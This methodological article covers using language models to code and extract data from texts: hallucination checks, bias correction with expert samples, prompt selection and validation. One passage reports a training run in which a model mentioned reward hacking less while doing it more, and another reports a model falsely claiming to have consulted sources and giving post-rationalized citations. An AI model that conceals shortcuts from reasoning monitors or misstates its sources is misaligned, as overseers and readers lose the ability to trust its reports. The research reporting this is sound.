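Some fields were probably difficult for any model, and the scoring was strict. A correct average counted as only partly correct if the model left out the range that the article also reported. Not counting any wrong answers they shared, the models gave the same response in 342 fields. Of those responses, 315 were fully correct and 27, or about 8%, were incomplete. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but its table adds up to 339 fields, or 88%.

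Comparing two models' answers should catch fabrication better than omission, because two models can easily overlook the same table but are less likely to invent the same number. Gong and colleagues report that the earlier pair of models reduced hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Running both newer models on all eight knee studies cost only $3.22. But both models may give the same false answer if it is common in their training text.

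### When reasons make errors harder to see

A written explanation sometimes exposes a mistake. Anyone who read s1.1's reasoning on the earlier ladder problem would have known not to trust its answer. But an explanation can also make a mistake harder to notice.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers harder to detect. They first used multiple-choice questions and measured the model's confidence by the probability of its chosen answer. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The table compares direct and step-by-step answers, in percent.

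| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 90.5 → 97.7 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic and professional subjects | 80.8 → 91.6 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, science | 67.4 → 87.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, academic and professional subjects | 54.6 → 77.4 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

Reasoning made the models more accurate but also more confident in the answers they still got wrong. On the science questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 2.3%, so a researcher might miss fewer errors overall even though each one was harder to find.

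The researchers then tried eight ways of detecting hallucinations in longer answers, with different models, datasets and step-by-step prompts. Detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. If the prompts had made no difference, about half would probably have got worse by chance, so the overall effect is modest. It was larger for methods in which a model judges its own answer.

One question was about the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With a prompt that broke the question into steps, a model introduced its wrong answer with "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it was answering from memory and had consulted neither. A reader could easily mistake this reference to sources for evidence. The model's stated certainty in the wrong answer also rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

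Comparing repeated answers worked better. The right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 runs in one test and 1 of 20 in another, so at least some runs contradicted the false answer. But if the right answer appears in only 5% to 20% of runs, there is a 33% to 77% chance that five runs will all miss it. Cheng and colleagues tested only open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

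A citation to a real source can also mislead. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, add them to the prompt and cite them in the answer. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model used to produce it. A model may instead answer from its training and then cite a document that fits, which they call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

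In data extraction, an unfaithful citation does little harm if the passage establishes the value, but it matters more if the passage only mentions the same topic. Unfaithful reasons also matter when a researcher uses them to revise a codebook, because the revision might address a reason that had no effect on the label.

Related evidence comes from training rather than prompting. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The frequency of words associated with reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, fell by 61%, while signs of the shortcuts themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them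 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less often. The result concerns training, so it doesn't show what happens if a researcher writes "Do not take shortcuts" in a prompt, but it does show that fewer mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning don't prove better behaviour.

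### Quotations that a program can check

A quotation is easier to check than a stated reason, because a program can't look up whether a reason is true. If the model returns a sentence from the article with each value, a short program can search the article for those sentences and flag any it can't find.

The program should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and types of quotation mark, which often change when software converts a PDF to text. It should also check that the value appears in the quotation, at least for names and numbers copied directly from the text. A full sentence is better evidence than a single word, because a word like "SPSS" might appear anywhere, including the reference list. A quotation may fail the search only because the model changed a word or the conversion scrambled a table, so a person should look at the failures before discarding any values.

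The table applies this check to the question of which statistical software an article used. The examples are invented.

| Value | Quotation from the model | Found in the article? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS 9.4 | "We performed all analyses in SAS 9.4." | Yes | Nothing |
| SPSS 25.0 | "We analysed the data using SPSS 25.0." | No | The model invented the sentence and the value |
| R | "Lopez and colleagues fitted their models in R." | Yes | The sentence describes someone else's study |
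| Not reported | None | Nothing to search for | The model overlooked a sentence in the appendix |

The check catches the invented sentence however convincing it sounds. It couldn't test a reason such as "The methods section states that the authors used SPSS", which contains no quotation to search for. But the quotation about R passes, because a match proves only that the sentence exists. It doesn't prove that the sentence answers the question, that the model relied on it, or that no other passage contradicts it.

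Judging by the sepsis results, an exact-match check on its own would mainly catch fabrications, which were a small share of the errors. Most of the errors that Oami and colleagues found were missing values, which have no quotation to match. Their category of incorrect values includes figures from the wrong treatment group or time point, and the model could support many of those with a genuine quotation. The check would also save time on values with a matching quotation, because a person could read one sentence instead of searching the whole trial report.

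Missing values need a separate check. For the software question, a program could search every article marked "not reported" for common names such as SPSS, SAS and Stata, and send any matches to a person. For outcome figures, a researcher could ask a second model to look only for the values the first left blank. Gemini's large improvement after self-review suggests that such a request can help when the first answer has many gaps, though the researcher would need to check the new values too.

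A second pass can also check whether a genuine quotation supports the value. Dunivin and colleagues recommend requesting brief reasons tied to the text in the first pass, so that the reviewer can judge whether they are sufficient. For the software question, the second prompt could be "Does this sentence describe the authors' own analysis?", which checks for the mistake in the R example. The prompt should include the surrounding paragraph, because "The models were fitted in R" doesn't show whose models they were.

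The order of the fields may also matter. If the model writes the quotation first, the value can depend on it, whereas a model that writes the value first can only look for a quotation that fits. The model might still choose a sentence to suit an answer from memory, so putting the quotation first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. As with the other fields, an enforced schema should allow an empty quotation for "not reported".

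A researcher who needs to know whether the model relied on a passage can delete it from a copy of the article and run the prompt again. If the answer changes to "not reported", the passage probably mattered. If the model still answers "SAS 9.4", it may have found this elsewhere in the article or supplied it from memory. Searching the rest of the article for "SAS" would help show which. The researcher would also need to compare several runs with and without the passage, because the answer might have changed even with the passage left in.

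## How do the remaining errors affect a study's findings?

Suppose a researcher uses a model to mark which of 10,000 news articles report a protest, and 1,000 of them do. The model finds 900 of those, so its sensitivity (also called recall) is 90%. Its specificity, the share of the other articles that it correctly leaves unmarked, is also 90%, so it wrongly marks 900 of the 9,000 others. Every answer has the permitted form, and 90% of the answers are right. But the model has marked 1,800 of the 10,000 articles, so the researcher would report the share that cover protests as 18% when the true figure is 10%.

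The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because there are nine times as many articles without a protest for the model to get wrong. If half the articles reported protests, the same error rates would give exactly 50%. In general,

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

A researcher who knows the two rates can solve this for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

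Here that gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%. In practice, the researcher has to estimate both rates by comparing the model's answers with reference labels.

### Errors that differ between groups

Most studies compare groups. If the error rates are the same in each group, the model's labels shrink the difference between groups to the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. True shares of 10% and 20% would appear as 18% and 26%. The researcher might miss a small difference, but on average these errors wouldn't create a difference where none exists, and the formula recovers the true shares.

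Problems arise when the error rates differ between groups. Say half of the articles come from national newspapers and half from local ones, and 10% of each report a protest. Local papers also write about car rallies and carnival marches, which the model mistakes for protests, so its specificity is 95% for national papers but only 85% for local ones. Sensitivity is 90% for both.

| | National papers | Local papers | Difference |
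|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Share marked by the model | 13.5% | 22.5% | 9 points |
| Corrected with the overall error rates | 4.4% | 15.6% | about 11 points |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The overall rates, both 90%, are accurate averages, but correcting with them makes the false difference larger. Using each group's own rates solves the problem but requires enough reference labels from each group. In a regression with several variables, that could mean labels for every combination of them. Collecting more articles doesn't remove the false difference, which is almost twelve standard errors from zero with 5,000 articles per group.

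*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, if two groups are the same size, a model that makes no errors in one and mislabels 10% of the other is still 95% accurate overall, but it can create a false difference of 10 percentage points between them. In a simulated regression in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time.

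Different models make different errors, so choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). In one example from *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the choice of model reversed the sign of a regression coefficient. In another, the models made similar errors, and the choice barely mattered.

### How often conclusions change

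*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem. It used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and survey answers. For each task, the researchers ran 18 models with five to seven prompts, producing 13 million labels in total. Most of the 199 prompts came from earlier studies or their coding guidelines, and 36% were paraphrases that the researchers generated.

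They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each regression once with the reference labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives the results for some of the models, in percent.

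| Labels from | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random guessing | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The first column covers hypotheses where the reference labels show no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they show one. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three columns. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40.5% on average.

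Accurate labels lowered the risk but didn't remove it. Baumann and colleagues report that several tasks with an F1 above 0.93 still had a risk of more than 50%. One task, on 489 essays, had an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. Another, on the relevance of tweets, had an F1 of 0.96 and a risk of 16%.

One possible explanation is their measure, weighted F1. If a category applies to 4% of the texts and the model never uses it, weighted F1 is still 0.94. The researcher would never find a false difference but would miss every real one, so the overall risk would be exactly 50%. Baumann and colleagues don't say whether this explains the essay task, but it is a reason to check F1 for the category in the hypothesis.

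Some of the changed conclusions are less alarming than they sound, because differences on only a few texts can move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold. For example, a p-value of 0.06 with the reference labels and 0.04 with the model's counts as a false difference. The rate of false differences approached 70% when the reference p-value was close to 0.05, but error rates were still substantial far from the threshold. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword rather than by information in the original dataset, so they may not resemble the comparisons researchers usually make.

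Prompts also appeared to matter little in the study when F1 was held constant. Whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, which was only 15% of the total. This estimate leaves out whatever a better prompt contributes by making the labels more accurate. The models were also limited to 20 tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning, and none is newer than 2025. Current models may do better, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 points.

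### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted result

The 31% risk applies when a researcher picks a model and a prompt without checking how they affect the findings. Someone who tries many combinations and reports the most convenient one can distort the findings far more. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Among hypotheses where the reference labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

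These figures are so high partly because there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false difference, at least one would do so 99% of the time. The figures measure how much selective reporting can distort findings, and are a poor guide to how a typical prompt performs. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, it was possible to produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and to hide a real one in 68.1%.

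Readers would have trouble noticing that a researcher chose a prompt for the findings it produced, because it looks as reasonable as the discarded ones. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if a researcher keeps revising the prompt while the findings look odd and stops once they look sensible. Fixing the prompt in advance helps. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports that in six of seven cases, selected results failed to carry over to the next model released.

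### Would human coders have agreed?

Baumann and colleagues treat the reference labels as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes/no category from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled all the texts using the same codebooks. The researchers had no training for the task and didn't discuss difficult cases, so the codebooks were their only guide to what the categories meant. In a smaller test, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts.

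In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Agreement between a model and the human coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. In the other seven studies, the human coders' alpha was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the models did.

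Models also disagreed more, with people and with each other, on texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, models matched a coder's label on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues then had specialists label 20 texts from each of two studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models were divided. For one category with an unclear codebook, clearer rules raised the human coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, though two small ones agreed less.

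Nakamura and colleagues conclude from this that a disagreement with a human label often reflects an ambiguous text or rule, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. Their human benchmark is low, because trained coders would probably have agreed with each other more. They also wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. But in three further studies with codebooks written by the original researchers, the strongest models again agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

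Llama 3.1 8B appears in both papers, with agreement close to the human level in one and a 36.6% risk of a wrong conclusion in the other. These results are compatible because agreement on individual texts doesn't determine whether a regression based on them will be correct. For example, a model could disagree with a coder on 10% of articles, as another coder might, but make most of its errors on articles from local newspapers. Equivalent agreement protects a study's findings only if the disagreements are also unrelated to the groups being compared. Nakamura and colleagues don't examine this in their main tests.

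Baumann and colleagues did not test how often replacing one human coder's labels with another's would change a conclusion. If two coders agree only moderately, regressions using their labels would sometimes differ too, and part of the 31% would reflect the ordinary variation that occurs when people code text.

They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguity should explain less of their result. However, many of their tasks, including the essay task with an F1 of 0.93, had only one human label per text, which can't reveal disagreement. The papers conflict over how to interpret a mismatch on such texts. As in Tai and Li's audit, which interpretation is right depends on whether the codebook determines the correct label.

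### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

If the codebook does settle most cases, a researcher can use a modest number of expert labels to remove the bias from a large number of model labels. The simplest method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Halterman and Keith adapt it to codebooks and language models. The corrected share is

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ)

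The first term is the share of all N texts that the model labels as protests. The second term uses a random sample of n texts that experts have labelled. Each label is 1 for a protest and 0 for anything else, so f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ, the model's label minus the expert's, is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a missed protest and 0 when the two labels match.

In the protest example, suppose experts label another 500 articles drawn at random from the same source. On average, the model would wrongly mark 45 of them and miss 5, overstating the share by 40/500, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 18% gives 10%. The researcher does not need to estimate sensitivity or specificity. If the researcher applied the method separately to national and local papers, it would subtract about 3.5 points from one share and 12.5 from the other, and the false difference would disappear.

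Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the idea to regression. It replaces each text's label with an adjusted value:

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, which can be the model's label. R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for expert labelling. A text that no expert saw keeps the value g. If experts label 5% of the texts and find one that the model wrongly marked as a protest, that text's value becomes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19.

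That value makes no sense as a label, but the text represents 20 others, most of which no expert checked. R/π averages 1 over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, so g cancels out and Y remains. The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted values. Egami and colleagues usually train a separate statistical model to produce g from the language model's label and other information about the text. They train it on one part of the expert-labelled texts and apply it to another, so that a text's own expert label doesn't influence its prediction.

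Neither method requires an accurate model, but both require correct expert labels and a known, nonzero chance of selection for every text. These chances can differ. A researcher could have experts label 20% of the articles on which two models disagree and 2% of the rest, as long as the calculation uses those probabilities. Picking the most recent, easiest or most ambiguous texts by hand makes the correction invalid, as *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* points out. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using the texts on which models disagree to improve a codebook, but those texts alone can't correct an estimate.

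The whole collection also has to be available when the sampling starts. The 2023 version of design-based supervised learning covers studies in which the label is the outcome, but not those that use it to explain something else. Halterman and Keith add that researchers can't use the same expert labels both to train a model and to correct its estimates. The same caution makes sense for labels used to refine the prompt, since the final prompt may fit those texts unusually well.

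### What the correction costs

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected share is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ_f²/N + σ²_(f−Y)/n)

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's labels and σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the differences between the model's and the experts' labels. Since n is usually much smaller than N, the second part tends to dominate. The table applies the formula to the invented example, with 10,000 model labels and 500 expert labels.

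| Method | Estimated share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only, 90% accurate | 18.0% | ± 0.8 points |
| Expert labels only | 10.0% | ± 2.6 points |
| Combined, model 90% accurate | 10.0% | ± 2.8 points |
| Combined, model 90% accurate, its labels given a weight of 0.46 | 10.0% | ± 2.1 points |
| Combined, model 98% accurate | 10.0% | ± 1.4 points |

Using only the model's labels gives the narrowest interval, but it is far from the true value. Combining them with the expert labels in the basic way is slightly worse than using the expert labels alone. When only 10% of articles report a protest, a model that is wrong on 10% of articles adds more noise than information. Giving its labels less weight fixes this, and Confidence-Driven Inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, chooses such a weight from the data. With a model that is 98% accurate, 500 expert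 labels are as informative as about 1,800 without a model.

The random sample removes the bias, and a better prompt can narrow the interval by making the model more accurate. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, on bills in the US Congress, their method's typical error was 14% smaller than that of expert labels alone when GPT-3 received no examples, and 31% smaller when the prompt included five.

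They also estimated how common various categories were, using an older open model and 100 expert labels. For misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, and its uncorrected estimate of the share was off by 9 percentage points on average. The confidence intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time before correction and 96.2% of the time after it. The typical error was 4.3 points with the correction and 5.0 points with expert labels alone. For types of hate speech, which the model labeled correctly only 36% of the time, the correction was barely better than expert labels alone, with a typical error of 3.6 points compared with 3.7.

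Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about these methods. In their tests, replacing some model labels with expert ones left a false-difference rate of 30% to 38%. The corrections lowered this rate, and Confidence-Driven Inference brought it to about the intended 5%. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 expert labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, with an overall risk of about 20%.

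Part of that increase in missed differences occurs because the uncorrected intervals were too narrow, and the correction widens them to reflect the real uncertainty. The increase still matters to a researcher looking for a small effect. With 100 expert labels and a mediocre model, corrected results will mostly be inconclusive. The choice of method also depends on which error is worse for the study. Researchers claiming a new discovery need protection against false differences, while those doing a first search for promising leads can tolerate more of them.

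### When the category is badly defined

All of these corrections assume that the experts' labels are correct. Halterman and Keith argue that this assumption fails if the codebook leaves out something that matters to the research question. The experts will then apply the incomplete definition faithfully, and the correction will move the model's estimate towards the wrong target.

Published definitions of "protest" differ on whether to include labour strikes and violence by protesters. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, does not count an event as a protest if the protesters are violent, while the Crowd Counting Consortium does.

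Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 documents to test how omitting violence by protesters from a codebook affects estimates of the effect of peaceful protests. In the simulation, peaceful protests had a small positive effect on the outcome, and violent ones had a strong negative effect. One codebook excluded violence by protesters, and the other didn't mention it. The researchers combined 1,000 expert labels with 10,000 model labels through design-based supervised learning, and repeated this 250 times at different levels of model accuracy.

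With the complete codebook, the estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete one, they were biased no matter how accurate the model was. As a hypothetical example, suppose a study is meant to measure the effect of peaceful protests, but its codebook doesn't exclude violent ones. Peaceful protests raise the opposition's vote by 1 point, violent ones lower it by 6, and a fifth of all protests are violent. The average effect of everything labelled "protest" is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6, or −0.4 points, which has the wrong sign. More expert labels would only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate.

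Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for a complete codebook. It should cover every aspect that specialists consider relevant, and two experts who work independently, using only its text, should agree almost perfectly. The second standard is hard to meet. Even after Nakamura and colleagues clarified their codebook, their coders fell well short of that standard, and the independent coders who used the credit-claiming codebook agreed even less.

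Halterman and Keith limit their argument to categories for which a complete codebook would give each text one right label. Nakamura and colleagues doubt that such a codebook is always possible, and propose reporting a range, calculated by counting all ambiguous texts first as outside the category and then as inside it. If 20% of texts clearly belong and 12% are ambiguous, the true share lies between 20% and 32%. To avoid reading every text, the researcher can use disagreement among models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, and correct that estimate with a random sample checked by people.

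Researchers examined how ambiguous passages affected a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in speeches at the United Nations. Of 200 randomly chosen passages, 24 were ambiguous even with a revised codebook. One called global warming a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't mention the Security Council, which the study's definition required. Both the uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates, because each assumed that every passage had one correct label. When the researchers allowed for every defensible reading of the ambiguous passages, they could no longer tell from the data whether the coefficient was positive or negative.

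## How should a researcher write, test and report the prompt?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers report peaceful protests and has 10,000 articles to code. A bare prompt might read, "Does this article report a protest? Answer yes or no." This leaves the model to determine whether a strike or a march planned for next week counts, and what to answer when the file contains only a login page.

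Prompts in published research often don't define the concept being measured. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading social science journals. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and didn't define it. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules for what to include and exclude.

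### From a bare prompt to a guided one

If a prompt doesn't define what the model is scoring, the errors can all go in the same direction. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) had a model score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. Their first prompt gave the scale but no definition. On ten conversations, Krippendorff's alpha with the expert scores was 0.222, and all seven errors were one point too high. In one explanation, the model called a goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it was also rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable. With a revised prompt that defined each score, alpha reached 0.894, the value that a single error in ten would produce here.

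For the protest study, a guided prompt could look like this:

> Decide what kind of gathering the newspaper article below reports. Use only the article. If it reports several gatherings, code the first protest.
>
> PEACEFUL PROTEST: People gathered in public to make a political or social demand, and the article reports no violence by them.
>
> VIOLENT PROTEST: People gathered in public to make a political or social demand, and some of them injured someone or damaged property.
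>
> NO PROTEST: The gathering was for sport, entertainment, worship or ceremony, or it has not happened yet, or the article reports no gathering.
>
> PURPOSE NOT STATED: The article reports a gathering but gives no reason for it.
>
> TEXT MISSING: The text is empty, is a login or error page, or breaks off before it describes an event.
>
> A strike is NO PROTEST unless the strikers also hold a march or rally.
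>
> Return JSON with two fields in this order: "quotation", a sentence copied from the article that supports the label, and "label", one of the five labels above. Leave "quotation" empty if the label is TEXT MISSING or the article reports no gathering.

No study has tested this prompt, and another project might define the labels differently. Each label has a condition that the model can look for in the article. Violent protests have their own label, so the researcher can later include or exclude them without recoding the articles. The last two labels are for articles that should not get a substantive answer.

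Fang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to give ambiguous goals the lower score. That may have helped on conversations where the model had been scoring too high, but readers can't tell from the resulting data whether a goal scored low because it was vague or because the model was unsure.

Published advice conflicts on how to word exclusions. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, advise researchers to avoid negations and describe what the model should code. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* recommends listing signs that a text does or doesn't belong in a category, with a yes/no question for categories that are easily confused. Neither tests the two wordings against each other. Reich and colleagues also added exclusions, such as one for emigration, to their own prompt for party manifestos. The protest prompt avoids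 most of the conflict by stating where excluded cases, such as strikes, belong.

### How much guidance is too much

Each round of testing tends to add rules to a prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how many rules five models could follow at once. The models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as starting with a given word, writing a fixed number of paragraphs, and including or avoiding certain words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all their rules, based on 160 essays per model at each number of rules.

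| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays followed every rule, and with 120 or more, none did. If errors were independent, more essays would have been perfect. For example, if Claude Sonnet 5 had the same independent chance of following each rule, its result for ten rules would put that chance at 99.4%, and about 60% of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect.

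Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt once it reaches around 40 rules, for example by splitting it into several requests, but didn't test whether this helps. Every rule in the experiment applied to every essay, so the number isn't a limit on the length of a codebook. A codebook with 15 categories and three rules for each has 45 rules, but only a few of them matter for an article about a car rally. The experiment gives more reason to avoid long lists of demands that apply to every answer, such as those about length, tone, wording and layout. A program can often handle these after the model has answered.

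Layout had no consistent effect when Eliav wrote the same rules in Markdown (a notation for headings and lists), plain text, prose and tables. Markdown and plain text usually gave similar results, though with 160 rules, Qwen 35B followed 4.8 percentage points more of them in plain text. With 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash did 18.1 points worse with prose than with plain text, while the other models showed almost no difference. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that spacing, separators and capitals could change some older models' accuracy by up to 76 points. These results don't support a general rule about layout, so a researcher should pick a readable layout and keep it fixed.

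In a second experiment, Eliav filled the prompt with up to 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented world. Up to about 64,000 tokens, the models correctly answered 98% to 100% of questions about these facts. Beyond that, the best layout depended on the model and the prompt's length. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly with plain text and 82% to 87% with the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, plain text worked best for Claude Sonnet 5.

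The models were also asked 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text, and they fabricated nothing. This is encouraging for shorter prompts, where they clearly weren't refusing every question, but they refused more often as prompts got longer. When a question contained a false statement about something in the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% of the time at 512,000 tokens. A refusal counted as correct when the fact was missing, so some of the perfect score may come from models that were refusing most questions.

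Eliav doesn't report what the prompt told the models to do when a fact was missing, so it is unclear how far the result depends on that instruction. The 5,760 answers also came from only 120 questions, repeated across models, layouts and runs. The results show that these models can avoid fabrication when facts are simple and clearly labelled, but a researcher can't assume they will do so with scanned articles that have damaged tables. Coding one article per request keeps the prompt well below the lengths at which refusals became common.

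### Develop, freeze, validate

Even a short prompt needs testing on articles that people have coded. If a researcher revises a prompt until it works on certain articles, its score on those articles will overstate its accuracy. Picking the highest-scoring of several finished prompts also inflates the score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher scores each on 100 articles. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% by luck alone. The effect is smaller, but still present, when the prompts make the same mistakes.

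Fang and colleagues therefore split the labelled texts, using 10% to 20% to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among the finished prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% to evaluate the chosen prompt. They also recommend deciding in advance how much agreement the study needs. In the protest study, the researcher might aim to mislabel at most 2% of articles without a protest. If 9,000 of the 10,000 articles report no protest, that allows up to 180 false positives.

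During development, the researcher reads every disagreement and finds its cause, as in the codebook audit described earlier. If the model keeps labelling carnival parades as protests, the prompt may need an example of a parade. If two coders disagree about a silent vigil, they have to agree on a rule before the model can follow it.

The researcher then freezes the prompt by saving its exact text with the schema, the model version and the settings, and runs it on the final set. If the researcher edits the prompt at all after seeing the results, the final set becomes development material, and the researcher needs new labelled articles to evaluate the edited prompt.

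### How many items to check

If a check of 300 random articles finds no fabrications, the true rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n articles is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3/n for large samples. The table gives this upper limit where the check found no errors and a 95% interval where it found some.

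| Items checked | Errors found | Plausible true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | up to 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1.0% |
| 300 | 15 | 3% to 8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | up to 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4% to 7% |

Desai and colleagues found that some researchers had checked very small samples, such as 50 of 68,000 posts. Even if those 50 had no errors, almost 4,000 posts in the full collection could be wrong.

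A performance estimate is often based on only part of the test sample. If 10% of articles report protests, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 that do. A model that finds 27 of those 30 has an estimated recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%. If the study compares groups, the estimate for each group is likewise based on only that group's share of the sample.

A model can have high overall accuracy even when many of the sentences it marks are irrelevant. Reich and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B to find sentences about migration in party manifestos. On American manifestos, 98% of its labels were correct, but human coders judged only 55% of the sentences it marked to be about migration. It often marked general statements about national values, diversity or border security.

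Random samples also often miss errors that occur only in unusual articles. If 2% of the files have missing text, and the model gives a fifth of those a substantive label, a random sample of 300 articles would contain about six files with missing text. There is a 30% chance that the model would get all of them right, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that TEXT MISSING works.

The researcher could plant more of these cases, such as a total of 150 login pages, error pages and articles cut off before the event. At the same error rate, the model would mislabel about 30 of them, which gives an interval of 14% to 27%. For data extraction, the researcher can delete a value from copies of real articles, after checking that it doesn't appear elsewhere in the text.

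A researcher should score planted items separately, because adding them to the random sample would exaggerate the overall error rate. If 2% of files have missing texts, a 20% error rate on those files amounts to only 0.4% of all files. The random sample includes the complete articles needed to detect a prompt that overuses TEXT MISSING.

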